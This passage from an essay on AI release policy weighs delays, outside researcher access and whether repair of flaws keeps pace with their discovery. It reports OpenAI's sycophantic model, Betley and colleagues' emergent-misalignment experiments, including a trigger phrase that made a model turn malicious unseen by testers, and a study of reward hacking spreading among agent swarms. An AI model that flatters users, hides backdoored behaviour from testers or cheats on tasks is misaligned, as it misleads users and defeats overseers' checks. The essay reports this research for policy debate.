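It fits the customer trial less well, because that was real use too, and its result was wrong. People tend to approve of an assistant that agrees with them. OpenAI had added customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably made the flattery worse, and then judged the result partly by customers' approval. The trial therefore shared a fault with the training, and a longer trial of the same kind would probably have made the company more confident in a bad model.

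A delay would have helped only if OpenAI had used the extra time differently. Another month of the same tests would have found nothing, but a few days spent investigating the testers' unease might have been enough. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that it would block a release over concerns like these even when the test results are good.

The repair was quick because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the earlier version. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Even OpenAI couldn't reverse any decisions people had made on the model's advice.

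### What laboratories found

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a stranger problem by experiment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

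Betley and his colleagues ran further experiments to narrow down the cause. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not become malicious in general. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter. In another version, they trained the model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. The model then gave malicious answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

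This is much closer to a strictly unknown problem. Many people had warned that a model might learn bad goals, but hardly anyone would have thought to test whether training it on careless code could make it hostile to humanity. The discovery counts against the idea that only public use can expose unforeseen problems. It came before anyone had reported harm from the effect, which may not be hard to repair. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that training such a model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour.

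But holding the technology back would have prevented this experiment. The researchers could train GPT-4o only because OpenAI had released it and let outsiders pay to fine-tune it, and the effect was weaker in some of the other models they tried. They learned by doing something unusual, under controlled conditions, to a model already in use. Their success is a good argument for giving outside researchers early access, which a company can do before it offers a model to the public.

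*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on groups of AI agents, with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing somebody accept a teammate's cheating. Rejecting the teammate's work did little to prevent this, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

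### Whether repair keeps up with discovery

Finding a problem protects people only if somebody then fixes it, and AI may speed up finding problems much more than fixing them. For example, volunteers maintain much of the world's free software in their spare time, and they have no more time to read reports of flaws when an AI system sends them hundreds.

When repair is slower than discovery, finding flaws faster mainly adds to the backlog. If testers find 100 flaws a month and engineers fix 60, 480 known flaws remain unrepaired after a year. If testers double their speed and engineers don't, 1,680 remain. The additional flaws already existed, and finding them lets engineers fix the worst first. But attackers can use similar AI to find the same flaws, and they need only one that nobody has fixed. Deutsch's policy of correcting errors depends on repair as well as discovery, and AI that speeds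 up discovery may leave repair almost as slow as before.

Some faults come from a technology's basic design, and engineers can't fix them one at a time. Gans points out that developers tend to concentrate on a few designs. By the time a harm appears, the leading design may be so far ahead that it is hard to switch to a safer one. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choices more than safety or efficiency did. He therefore wants governments to pay for work on alternative designs before anyone needs them.

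Gans also recommends preparing to limit the damage, for example by investing in computer security and tools against misinformation. In his model, when people learn about harms by using the AI and can later stop using it, such preparations make it less urgent to find a harm quickly, because the harm does less damage while it lasts.

A slowdown in capability could let testers and engineers catch up, provided they keep working at full speed while new models come out less often. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve a quarter of computing power for safety research would push companies in that direction. It would help less where safety work is held up by something other than a shortage of computing power. For example, extra chips would not have sped up Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons, and newer models came out before that trial ended.
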